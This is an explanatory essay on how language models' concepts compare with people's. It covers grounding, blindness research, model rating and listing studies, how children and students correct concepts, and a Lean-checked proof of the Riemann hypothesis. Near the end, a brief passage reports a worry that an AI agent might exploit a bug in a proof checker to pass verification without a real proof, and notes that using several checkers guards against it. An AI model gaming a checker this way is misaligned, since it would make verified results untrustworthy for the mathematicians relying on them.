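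People born blind can feel that a ball is round and a cat is furry, and can compare a dog's size with their own. Kim's blind participants had probably never touched a hippo, but they had touched fur and skin, so they understood the options when asked whether a hippo has fur or skin. Blind people learn about hippos much as Harnad's learner finds out about zebras. Colour can't be felt or heard, so it is the best test case, but a blind person who learns that ripe strawberries are red has usually held and eaten strawberries.

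Blind people also learn language from others in shared situations, and they have practical reasons to care about colour, such as matching a shirt to trousers. In people born blind, areas at the back of the brain that normally handle vision respond to language, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021). A text-only model has no body or senses, but it receives far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it might reach similar answers about colour in a different way. Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable, and uses the research only to question whether people strictly need visual experience to understand visual words.

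Even in the most extreme human cases, people have some sensory contact with the world. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and described grasping what words were for when her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other. Nobody has tested a person who grew up with no senses. The studies of blindness therefore show that people can do without one source of grounding, but not whether they could do without all of them.

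### Motor, concrete and abstract concepts

People can probably understand an action without being able to perform it or simulate it with the same part of the body. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Caramazza ran eight experiments in which people born without arms, or with severely shortened ones, watched other people's hand movements. The participants could recognise, predict and remember the movements as efficiently as other people. They could see and had bodies, so the study doesn't show that action concepts need no bodily experience at all. Still, the evidence permits the claim that the motor system often becomes active when people read about actions and sometimes affects how quickly or accurately they respond. The motor system may also be essential for skills such as riding a bicycle.

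Concepts of visible objects seem to depend more on the senses, but mainly in their details. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted people described objects or acted them out without speaking. The two groups shared much of their knowledge and differed most on animals. Blind people used fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't usually handle, but not for objects that people do. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two places are, yet blind people's brains still had areas specialised for living things. A particular sense therefore seems to shape a concept without being necessary for having it. People plausibly need some sensory experience to acquire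 concepts of objects, but this is still an open question.

The evidence is weakest for abstract concepts, which are a large part of ordinary language. Trott cites an estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that even five words of speech have a 95% chance of including one as abstract as "freedom". Some abstract words clearly have bodily origins, such as the German *begreifen* ("comprehend"), which comes from *greifen* ("grasp"). But a metaphor may explain how a word got its meaning without being part of how people understand it today. *At the Mercy of Strategies*, a 2013 review, describes an experiment in which simple motor verbs activated sensorimotor brain areas but abstract verbs built from them did not.

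For people born blind, colour may be an abstract concept. In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) compared blind people's brain responses to words such as "red", "justice" and "cup". They found that activity in the anterior temporal lobe depended on whether people could perceive what a word referred to. Caramazza, who worked on the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red in the way that "you and I learn about quarks", by hearing it described and hearing the word used.

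Barsalou replies to critics that theories without sensory simulation have done even worse at explaining abstract concepts, and cites growing evidence that sensory and motor information is central to them. He also admits that little is known about these concepts. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, are sympathetic to grounded cognition but think its two leading theories, Barsalou's and the metaphor theory, became too elaborate too early. The evidence so far supports the claim that people sometimes draw on bodily experience when they think about freedom or justice, but not that they have to.

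## How closely do models' concepts match people's?

Researchers can compare people and models by giving models the tasks psychologists use to study human concepts. Agreement ranges from almost perfect to very poor, and often depends more on the task than on the model.

### Measuring agreement

Many studies use rating norms, which are the average scores a group of people give to words on a scale. One scale runs from 1 for very calming words to 9 for very exciting ones. On other scales, people rate how much they experience a thing by smelling it, or by moving their legs. In an odd-one-out task, people see three things and choose the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. In property listing, people write down whatever a word brings to mind, and researchers sort the answers into categories.

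A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 but only 14% for 0.38. Constant differences don't affect a correlation, so a model that rated every word two points too high could still score 1.

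People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model could predict their answers. Researchers call this limit the human ceiling and usually estimate it from how closely the average answers of two separate groups of people would agree.

Representational similarity analysis compares how a model and people arrange a whole set of concepts. Researchers use all of the model's ratings to calculate the distance between every two words, do the same with people's ratings, and correlate the two tables of distances. They use all the ratings because two words can be alike in one respect but not overall. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pasta and roses, which both have strong smells, although pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too.

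### Colours and tones

Language alone carries a surprising amount of information about what people see and hear. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other sensations were. In the main experiment, the models were given only written specifications, such as a tone's frequency or the code web designers use for a colour.

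The best correlations between models' ratings and people's were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colours, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute. The score for consonants was close to the ceiling of 0.63, which reflects how well people's ratings agreed with each other. When the researchers used GPT-4's ratings to map the colours, they got a colour wheel, much as Saysani had with ratings from people born blind. The ratings of tones formed a spiral that brought notes an octave apart close together.

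A colour code specifies amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could calculate how similar two codes are without knowing anything else about colour. To check this, the researchers replaced the codes with ordinary colour names, and GPT-4's correlation fell only to 0.79. It was 0.77 with images of the colours, and still 0.53 when they replaced each colour with words that people associate with it.

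The models were less reliable at naming colours. GPT-4 chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of 330 standard colours, while people chose it for only 15. But when the researchers asked in Russian, GPT-4 separated dark blue from light blue, as Russian speakers do.

Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how much one can learn about perception from language. The models had learned how colours are related, which Chalmers's colour scientist could also learn in her black-and-white room. So the experiments are good evidence about how accurate the models' concepts are, but they don't show whether anything connects a model's concept of red to the colour itself.

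### Sorting 1,854 objects

The best-known odd-one-out data cover 1,854 objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices, but the objects can form about a billion triplets. Researchers therefore look for a short list of numbers for each object that lets them predict people's choices, including those for triplets nobody has judged. One number might represent how animal-like the object is.

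*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) collected 4.7 million such choices from language models and from multimodal models, which also take images. The researchers needed 66 numbers per object to predict the choices. Most of the results resembled the human data. The objects fell into similar groups, people could interpret the numbers, and the arrangement matched activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are "not identical to human ones" but share fundamental similarities with them.

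Choices can match even when the reasons for them differ. Two people might both pick the flamingo, one because it is alive and the other because it is pink. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) say it is still an open question whether the agreement between people and models is superficial or reflects the same underlying dimensions.

A model doesn't need images, or training on feedback, to learn much of this structure. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" to a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict text, and it had to supply the word. After 24 examples of the task, it was right 89% of the time. It also seemed to do more than look words up. If one example paired a description with a wrong word, the model at first repeated that word when given the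 same description. After enough correct examples of other concepts, it gave the right one.

The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity for each description and used it to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions were right 52% of the time, a little over halfway between chance (33%) and the maximum that disagreement among people allows (about 68%). An older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers reached 43%. The model's internal activity was much better at predicting how people rank things on a single property, such as animals by speed. Across 52 such rankings, the median correlation with people was 0.82.

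The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. The comparison was a little unfair, because people saw photographs while the model had only descriptions, but this probably doesn't fully explain the result. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements have a similar structure for images and language. Ningyu Xu and colleagues compare the model to people born blind, who also differ most from sighted people on colour. They suggest that text may be an inefficient way to learn about colour, or may leave out some of the information.

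### Smell, touch and movement

Qihui Xu and colleagues covered far more kinds of concept, including abstract ones, by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 English words that people had already rated. Seven of the scales weren't tied to a particular sense or movement, and measured such things as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six were about senses, including sensations inside the body, and five were about moving parts of the body. The models initially replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing.

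For each scale, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
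| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On some scales, such as pleasantness, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings more than those people's ratings agreed with one another. This is probably because GPT-4's ratings resemble an average of many people's opinions, and an average usually predicts an individual's ratings better than another individual's ratings do.

Representational similarity analysis gave similar results. The models' arrangement of words matched people's best on the non-sensory scales. For the two OpenAI models, the match was only slightly worse on the sensory scales but much worse on the movement scales. For the two Google models, it was much worse on both, by about the same amount.

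Qihui Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' weakness on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The difference would be superficial in Adler's sense if the first explanation is right, since more descriptions would remove it, but it might not be if the second is right. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because a model trained on ordinary text lacks both the descriptions and a body.

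These models are now old. The researchers collected the OpenAI models' answers in May and June 2023 and used the first version of Gemini. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 newer models a comparable task, with 751 nouns and 14 scales. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.87. The table shows the average correlations for several kinds of scale.

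| Model | Senses | Own movement | Emotion, thought and morality | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The weakness on sensory ratings seems to have largely disappeared in the strongest models, although the two studies used different words and questions. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave sensory ratings unrelated to people's, while the version with 27 billion parameters did well. Models still do poorly on movement, and larger models aren't reliably better. But only one of the 14 scales was about movement, so an oddity in that question could have a large effect on the result.

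Even where models' concepts match people's, the models learned them very differently. Qihui Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

### Do pictures help?

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. Qihui Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images make a model's concepts more human, they should help most on scales closely related to sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The results matched this prediction, and how closely a scale relates to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

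Marjieh and colleagues had looked for a similar effect and not found it. GPT-4 was better than earlier models at judging the similarity of colours, but it had improved about as much on pitch, taste and consonants, which images don't show. They thought richer training text was the more likely cause. Qihui Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4.

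In the 2026 study, adding images to training seemed to make no difference or even to make models' ratings less like people's. Chlapanis and colleagues compared text-only and image-trained versions of the Qwen3 model at two sizes. The text-only version's ratings were closer to people's at both sizes, with correlations of 0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair and 0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller.

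None of these comparisons isolates the effect of images. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways, and the paired Qwen models may also have had different training data. A better experiment would train two models that differ only in whether they receive images.

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Qihui Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take the study's results to show that human concepts combine information from language and the senses. But they ask how much sensory information language already contains. If people's descriptions of lemons convey most of what matters about how lemons look, pictures of lemons may add little to a model's ratings.

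### Listing what comes to mind

The largest disagreements appear when models have to list properties. Chlapanis and colleagues took 293 abstract nouns from a German study and asked each of the 21 models for four properties, situations or associations per word. Their example answers for "sympathy" were "hug", which people can see and feel; "friends", which is social; "joy", which is an internal state; and "sun", which is only an association. Another language model sorted all the answers into these categories. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that human sorting would have made little difference to the main results.

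They then compared the lists word by word. If people mention internal states more often for "grief" than for "theory", a model with similar concepts should do the same. For each category, they calculated a correlation across all the words, then averaged the four correlations.

| | Internal states | Word associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) |
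| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

No model scored above 0.38. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the best model scored 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on word associations. That label is a little misleading, because the category also includes abstract ideas that describe the concept. A model that listed "equality" for "justice" would raise its share of associations, even though that is a reasonable answer. The finding that models mention internal states less often than people do is easier to interpret.

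The gap seems to be larger for abstract concepts but substantial for concrete ones too, although the researchers describe it as specific to abstract concepts. On 119 concrete words, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.53, and the ceiling was again 0.92.

Some of the gap could have come from the procedure. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, though this wouldn't explain the gap in the second. A limit of four properties might also have kept feelings off the list. But when the researchers asked the three models in the table for twelve properties, internal states still made up only about half the human share or less. Telling the models to answer like an ordinary person raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed GPT-5.4's. Telling them to recall their own experiences of the word made all three models' answers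 less like people's.

### Why ratings and lists disagree

Models therefore seem to have information about a word's connection with emotion, but rarely mention the emotion unless asked. Differences between the two tasks' words and categories don't explain this. On the 93 words and three categories that the tasks shared, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

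A rating question names the property, so a model asked how strongly "funeral" is related to emotion only has to judge that one connection. To list four properties, it has to choose among the many true things it could say about funerals. Ratings mostly test what someone knows about a concept, while lists also depend on which parts of that knowledge come to mind first. Similarly, most of the blind people in Connolly's study could name the colours of fruits but didn't use colour to sort them.

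The models' internal activity supports this explanation. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for relevant features in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. For most scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features tracked people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. One feature responded to emotions and motives, and another to food. When the researchers strengthened a feature for internal states in the 4B model, the model listed more such states.

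The features weren't a perfect match, and some also responded to unrelated words. Among the features the researchers could easily inspect, the one that best tracked movement seemed to respond to forceful or momentous events. Both models also come from one family, and larger models may work differently. But the experiment suggests that at least some models have the relevant information but don't use it as people do when listing properties. Ningyu Xu and colleagues raise the similar possibility that language models form good representations of concepts from descriptions but don't necessarily draw on them when writing ordinary text.

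Training on feedback may be partly responsible. Companies train models to give helpful answers, and a helpful account of "grief" might look more like a dictionary entry than a memory. Chlapanis's team tested two models before and after this later training, using the same prompt. Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 0.41 to 0.37, and Qwen3 8B's fell from 0.45 to 0.36. The earlier versions also mentioned more internal states, but they needed extra examples to do the task, which may have influenced their answers. Even the earlier versions scored less than half the ceiling.

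There is no correct answer to what "justice" should bring to mind, so a low score on this task isn't a mistake in the ordinary sense. The lists are therefore weak evidence about whose concept of justice is more accurate. They are better evidence that the underlying mechanisms differ, though the difference might lie in how a system selects what to say rather than in the concept itself.

### One arrangement or several

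If a model's answers depend this much on the task, they may not come from a single arrangement of concepts. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared three tasks: listing and checking properties, choosing which of two words is more like a third, and rating how similar two things are. For each task, they used the answers to place the 30 concepts on a map, then measured how much of the variation in one map's distances the other maps explained.

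| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Properties and ratings | 84% | Less than 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | Less than 50% |

People's maps agreed well with one another, even though the property lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other answers came from Americans two decades later. GPT-3's maps agreed less, although a single model had produced all three. A study that used only property lists would not have shown this difference, because GPT-3's list-based map accounted for 89% of the variation in people's list-based map.

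Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a common core of conceptual knowledge that stays much the same from task to task, while a language model works out each word's meaning from the surrounding text. Changing the instructions could then change the model's concept. Similarly, one network seemed to reconstruct its map of Manhattan at every turn.

Ningyu Xu's team reached a more favourable conclusion about Llama 3. Its arrangement of concepts became very stable as they gave it more examples, and the arrangement after 24 correlated at 0.97 with the one after 120. But they varied the examples and kept the task the same, so the results don't conflict. A model could have a stable arrangement for matching words to descriptions and a different one for rating similarity.

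GPT-3 is also far behind current models, and 30 familiar objects are a small sample of anyone's concepts. People might look less consistent on harder subjects. Some people predicted that water would leave a curved hose in a straight line but that a ball would leave a curved tube in a curve. They didn't seem to have a common core of knowledge about motion behind both answers.

### Compression and typical birds

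*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examines the lists of numbers that models use to represent words, rather than the models' answers to questions. It uses classic data from Rosch and others, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. Because this method requires access to the models' internals, the study covers more than 40 open models and none of the leading commercial ones.

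Researchers first used an algorithm to sort each model's representations into groups. With each model's best layer, agreement between these groups and people's categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT, a much smaller model, reached 0.60.

The models did worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so we might expect a model's representation of "robin" to be closer than that of "penguin" to its representation of "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, and BERT, among the best, reached only 0.38. These figures come from the models' input layer, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers before the network processes it. The layers that best separated the categories did even worse on typicality. But these results don't show that a model would answer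 wrongly if asked which bird is more typical.

Shani's team then asked how efficiently people and models group things. A few broad categories are simple but lump different things together, while many narrow ones preserve detail but are harder to keep track of. The researchers score this trade-off by adding two measures, complexity and distortion, so a lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. For N items in groups of size n, this is log₂N − (1/N) Σ n log₂n. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group.

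Suppose that a model places four animals along a line, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a trout at 10 and a cod at 11. The possible groupings include these:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| Birds and fish | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each animal separate | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Dividing the animals into birds and fish gives the best score. It uses one bit, but brings each animal close to the centre of its group.

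The groups derived from models always scored better than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information aggressively, while people keep apparently inefficient categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning. If so, the two kinds of concept serve different purposes, which accuracy alone wouldn't reveal.

However, the measure seems to favour the models. Distortion depends on distances between a model's own representations, and the algorithm that groups them tries to keep those distances small. People's categories didn't develop to fit any model's representations, so they would probably score worse even if people and models thought about birds in much the same way. The result shows that human categories aren't the most compact way to divide up a model's representations, but it doesn't settle whether people value detail more than models do.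 The weak correlations with typicality are better evidence on that.

### Size and family resemblance

If people and models differed only in how much they had learned, larger models should usually match people better. Sensory ratings fit this prediction, since the correlation rose from −0.09 for the small version of Gemma 3 to 0.70 for the large one. But the property lists don't fit it, since the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.20 between the same two versions, and the small Qwen3 8B tied with Llama 3.1 70B for the highest score.

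The gap doesn't shrink as models get larger, which suggests that they need something other than more of the same training. Chlapanis and colleagues think this might be a new training technique or a different type of network. Models might also need a body, but the flat trend doesn't support that explanation in particular. Models scored better before training on feedback, which suggests that this training causes some of the gap.

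The models' lists also resembled one another more than they resembled people's, even when the models came from different companies. Combining the answers of all 21 models raised the correlation with people only to 0.39, so a lack of variety within a single model doesn't explain this. Models may share a way of handling abstract words that people don't have. But they also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them in similar ways, which could also make their lists alike. Insurance brokers would probably list more similar things for "risk" than a broker and a rock climber would, but that wouldn't show that brokers have a different kind of concept.

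Models may resemble one another more as they become more capable. Ningyu Xu's team compared 67 models and found that the better ones arranged concepts in more similar ways. The team connects this to the hypothesis that AI models are converging on a single representation of reality. If so, people might share that representation, but models could also become more like one another without becoming more like people. In Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios, two of the most accurate models matched people less closely in which questions they got wrong.

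A model's ratings may correlate highly with people's partly because it saw some of those ratings in training, since people's ratings of thousands of words are publicly available. Marjieh's team avoided this problem for pitch and consonants by collecting new ratings, and the models still did well. But a model could rate how strongly things smell just as people do without ever having smelled anything, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out a difference in kind.

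A low correlation doesn't establish a difference in kind either, which by Adler's definition requires one side to have a property that the other lacks. The models in *The Grounding Gap* listed feelings and other internal states, but less often than people did.

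## What happens when a concept fails: who notices, and what corrects it?

People's concepts and language models' concepts both fail in unfamiliar cases, but some critics argue that human concepts differ in kind because people keep repairing them. A person whose prediction fails is surprised, investigates and changes their mind. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can repeat a mistake that someone corrected in the previous conversation.

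Repairing a concept involves noticing an error, working out its cause and making a change that lasts. People are often good at noticing errors but bad at making lasting changes.

### Balls that roll through walls

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested whether surprise helps 11-month-old infants learn. In the first of four experiments, some infants watched a toy roll behind a screen towards a solid wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy had either stopped at the wall or apparently gone through it. Other infants watched the experimenter hide a toy behind one screen, then saw it either there or behind a second screen. All 40 infants had ten seconds to look at the result.

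The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a hidden speaker played a sound such as a squeak. Later, the same sound played while the toy and a new one moved together. Infants who had seen an impossible event looked more at the toy that went with the sound, so they seemed to have learned the connection. Those who had seen an ordinary event showed no sign of learning it. Two more experiments checked that the infants weren't just staring at a strange toy or paying more attention to everything. The effect disappeared when the test used a different sound, and when the experimenter taught the infants about a toy that had done nothing odd.

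In the last experiment, another 40 infants had a minute to play. Those who had seen a toy break a physical rule preferred it to a new toy. They also tended to bang a toy that had gone through a wall and drop one that had floated in mid-air, as if testing whether the first was solid and whether the second would fall.

The groups had only ten infants each, and the result for dropping alone fell just short of statistical significance. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports that psychologists still disagree about whether infants look longer at impossible events because they are surprised or because of how the events look. But a preference for unusual-looking events wouldn't easily explain why infants bang one toy and drop the other. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a related result from Sim and Xu, who showed 13-month-olds balls being drawn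 from boxes containing balls of many colours. Infants spent more time reaching into a box if all the balls drawn from it had been the same colour.

Surprise is only a rough guide to what is worth learning. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that a child who attended only to the most surprising things could get stuck watching the pattern of raindrops, which is always new but can't be learned. The infants also gave no sign of revising their concept of a solid object. They learned something about one toy and kept the general rule, which was sensible because walls do stop balls.

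### Blickets and gears

Older children can work out causes from a few events. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes studies in which Alison Gopnik and colleagues showed children aged two to four a machine and told them that "blickets make the machine go". In one sequence, object A lit up the machine by itself, object B didn't, and the two together lit it up twice. In another, A lit it up three times by itself, while B failed once and then succeeded twice. In both sequences, the machine lit up every time A was on it and two of the three times B was. But after the first sequence children said only A was a blicket, and after the second they said both were. They seemed to recognize that A could explain the joint successes.

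A more direct way to find a cause is to change one thing and keep the rest the same. Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, give the example of someone who sleeps badly after drinking wine at parties. Going to a party sober would help show whether the wine or the party is the cause.

They tested this kind of reasoning with a toy that had a switch and two gears. Both gears spun when the switch was on, which was consistent with four explanations. Removing one gear at a time distinguishes them:

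| How the toy works | Gear B without A | Gear A without B |
|---|---|---|
| A pushes B | Still | Spins |
| B pushes A | Spins | Still |
| The switch moves each gear separately | Spins | Spins |
| Each gear needs the other | Still | Still |

An experimenter removed the gears while the children watched, then asked them to choose the correct explanation from three pictures. Each child did this twice, and between 55% and 60% of the children in each group were right both times, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Another 16 children did no better than chance. They saw the same movements but couldn't see the switch, so they couldn't tell whether a gear had stopped because the other was missing or because the toy was off.

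The results were weaker when 40 children experimented for themselves. Half of those who played alone tested both gears separately, as did 22 of the 28 who played in pairs. But of the 18 who produced all the evidence needed to see that one gear pushed the other, only 7 chose the right picture, while 10 thought each gear moved by itself. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the gears' identical appearance misled the children. Four- to six-year-olds did select informative actions and learn from them in Lapidow and Walker's *Informative experimentation in intuitive science*, which used a simpler choice between two possible gear systems.

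Children can learn from interventions before they can reliably design them, and the clearest results come from children watching someone else intervene. This matters for the comparison with language models because text contains many reports of other people's interventions, such as recipes, repair manuals and scientific papers.

### Mistakes that survive teaching

Adults can keep a wrong concept through years of correction. Many of the students who drew curved paths for a ball leaving a tube had taken physics courses. In 1998, the physicist Richard Hake collected results from 6,542 students in 62 introductory courses, mostly on the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test with wrong answers based on common misconceptions. Hake measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

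g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

On average, classes achieved 23% of the possible improvement in traditional courses and 48% in courses where students regularly worked on problems and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers. A class that started with a score of 45% would therefore finish at about 58% with traditional teaching and 71% with regular problems and feedback. Even the better method left about half of the possible improvement unachieved. Teachers volunteered their data, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

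Practice doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken concept. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak reported in 2002 that 27 Korean university students had each solved between 300 and 2,900 mechanics problems, yet still had many common misconceptions. Those who had solved more problems understood little better. This may be because students can get the right number from a formula without using the mistaken concept, so nothing exposes it. Everyday experience is no more likely to expose the belief that motion requires a force, since objects do slow down when people stop pushing them.

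People who learn the correct theory seem to keep their old one. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 students in 2012 to judge statements as true or false. The students were slower and less accurate on statements where intuition conflicts with science, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", than on statements where the two agree, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". People often repair a concept by adding a better one and learning to suppress the first.

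### A bag of map pieces

In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”* (November 2025), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggests that language models don't repair their picture of the world as people do. He imagines photographing small pieces of a world map, putting the photographs in a bag and losing the map. A person would try to reassemble the whole map, but he suggests a language model would leave the pieces in the bag. It could join three or four to answer a question, but it would never infer continental drift from how the continents look, or notice that the pieces can't all fit together.

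The main evidence was Wentworth's experience using models for mathematics. The models would define a symbol in one part of a proof and later use it in a way that was incompatible with the definition. A person who works from an intuitive picture of why a theorem is true can check each line against that picture, so Wentworth took the inconsistency to show that models had no such picture. This resembles Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding, except that Wentworth also claims that models fail to notice the fractures.

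Wentworth said he was writing as a sceptic for the sake of argument. He accepted that larger models could assemble larger consistent pieces, but replied that people can notice and fix an inconsistency without needing a bigger brain. He wasn't very confident about that.

Several commenters doubted that people are so consistent. One had played a video game for dozens of hours before realising that two of their own rules of thumb contradicted each other. Another described a three-year-old who speaks in fluent sentences but, after a five-hour flight, asks whether they are near a parent's office, which is an hour from home by train. Explaining doesn't help, but an older sibling understands without being told, so in this case, correction seems to depend on the brain maturing. Millions of people looked at good maps without thinking of continental drift, although one commenter remembered having the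 idea as a child.

Another commenter blamed the way people use models, comparing a model to someone who has the same debate a hundred times and forgets each one, while their opponent remembers everything. That person would start to look stupid because they couldn't retain what they learned, even if they understood each debate. Someone else suggested keeping a permanent list of what every symbol means and having the model check each new passage against it.

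One reply proposed a test: mixing together the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names, then asking a model to reconstruct both. If Wentworth is right, it seems that models should improve at this unusually slowly. A year later, models had done something much harder, though with a lot of help.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved it. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

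A Lean proof that long can't contain the mistake Wentworth described. Suppose a proof in English starts with "let n = 2k", where k is a whole number, and a page later includes the statement "n is odd". A tired reader might miss the contradiction. Lean keeps track of n's definition and accepts the second statement only with a proof that n is odd, which doesn't exist. The parts of the proof therefore have to be consistent with each other, whether or not the writer has any picture of the whole.

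Checking each step makes long arguments much more reliable. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, its chance of writing a flawless 1,000-step proof is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, it can finish the proof in about 1,010 attempts at steps. So the consistency of the finished proof is little evidence of how consistent Claude would have been without Lean checking its steps.

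The checker can reject a false step, but it can't supply a plan. Every step of a proof can be valid and still lead nowhere, so someone has to choose intermediate results that fit together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said this argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That breadth is hard to reconcile with a limit of three or four pieces.

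The best evidence about who made the plan is Alpöge's announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". So Alpöge seems to have chosen the general approach, and Claude many of the steps. Alpöge couldn't have kept the whole argument consistent by checking it himself, since he says he hasn't yet mastered parts of the mathematics (Januschewsky, 2026, *Riemann-Beweis mit Claude*).

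People also settled what the proof was about. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Several programs then checked the proof itself. Breitner, who wrote one of these checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of finding a proof. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked. Using several checkers reduces this risk, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others.

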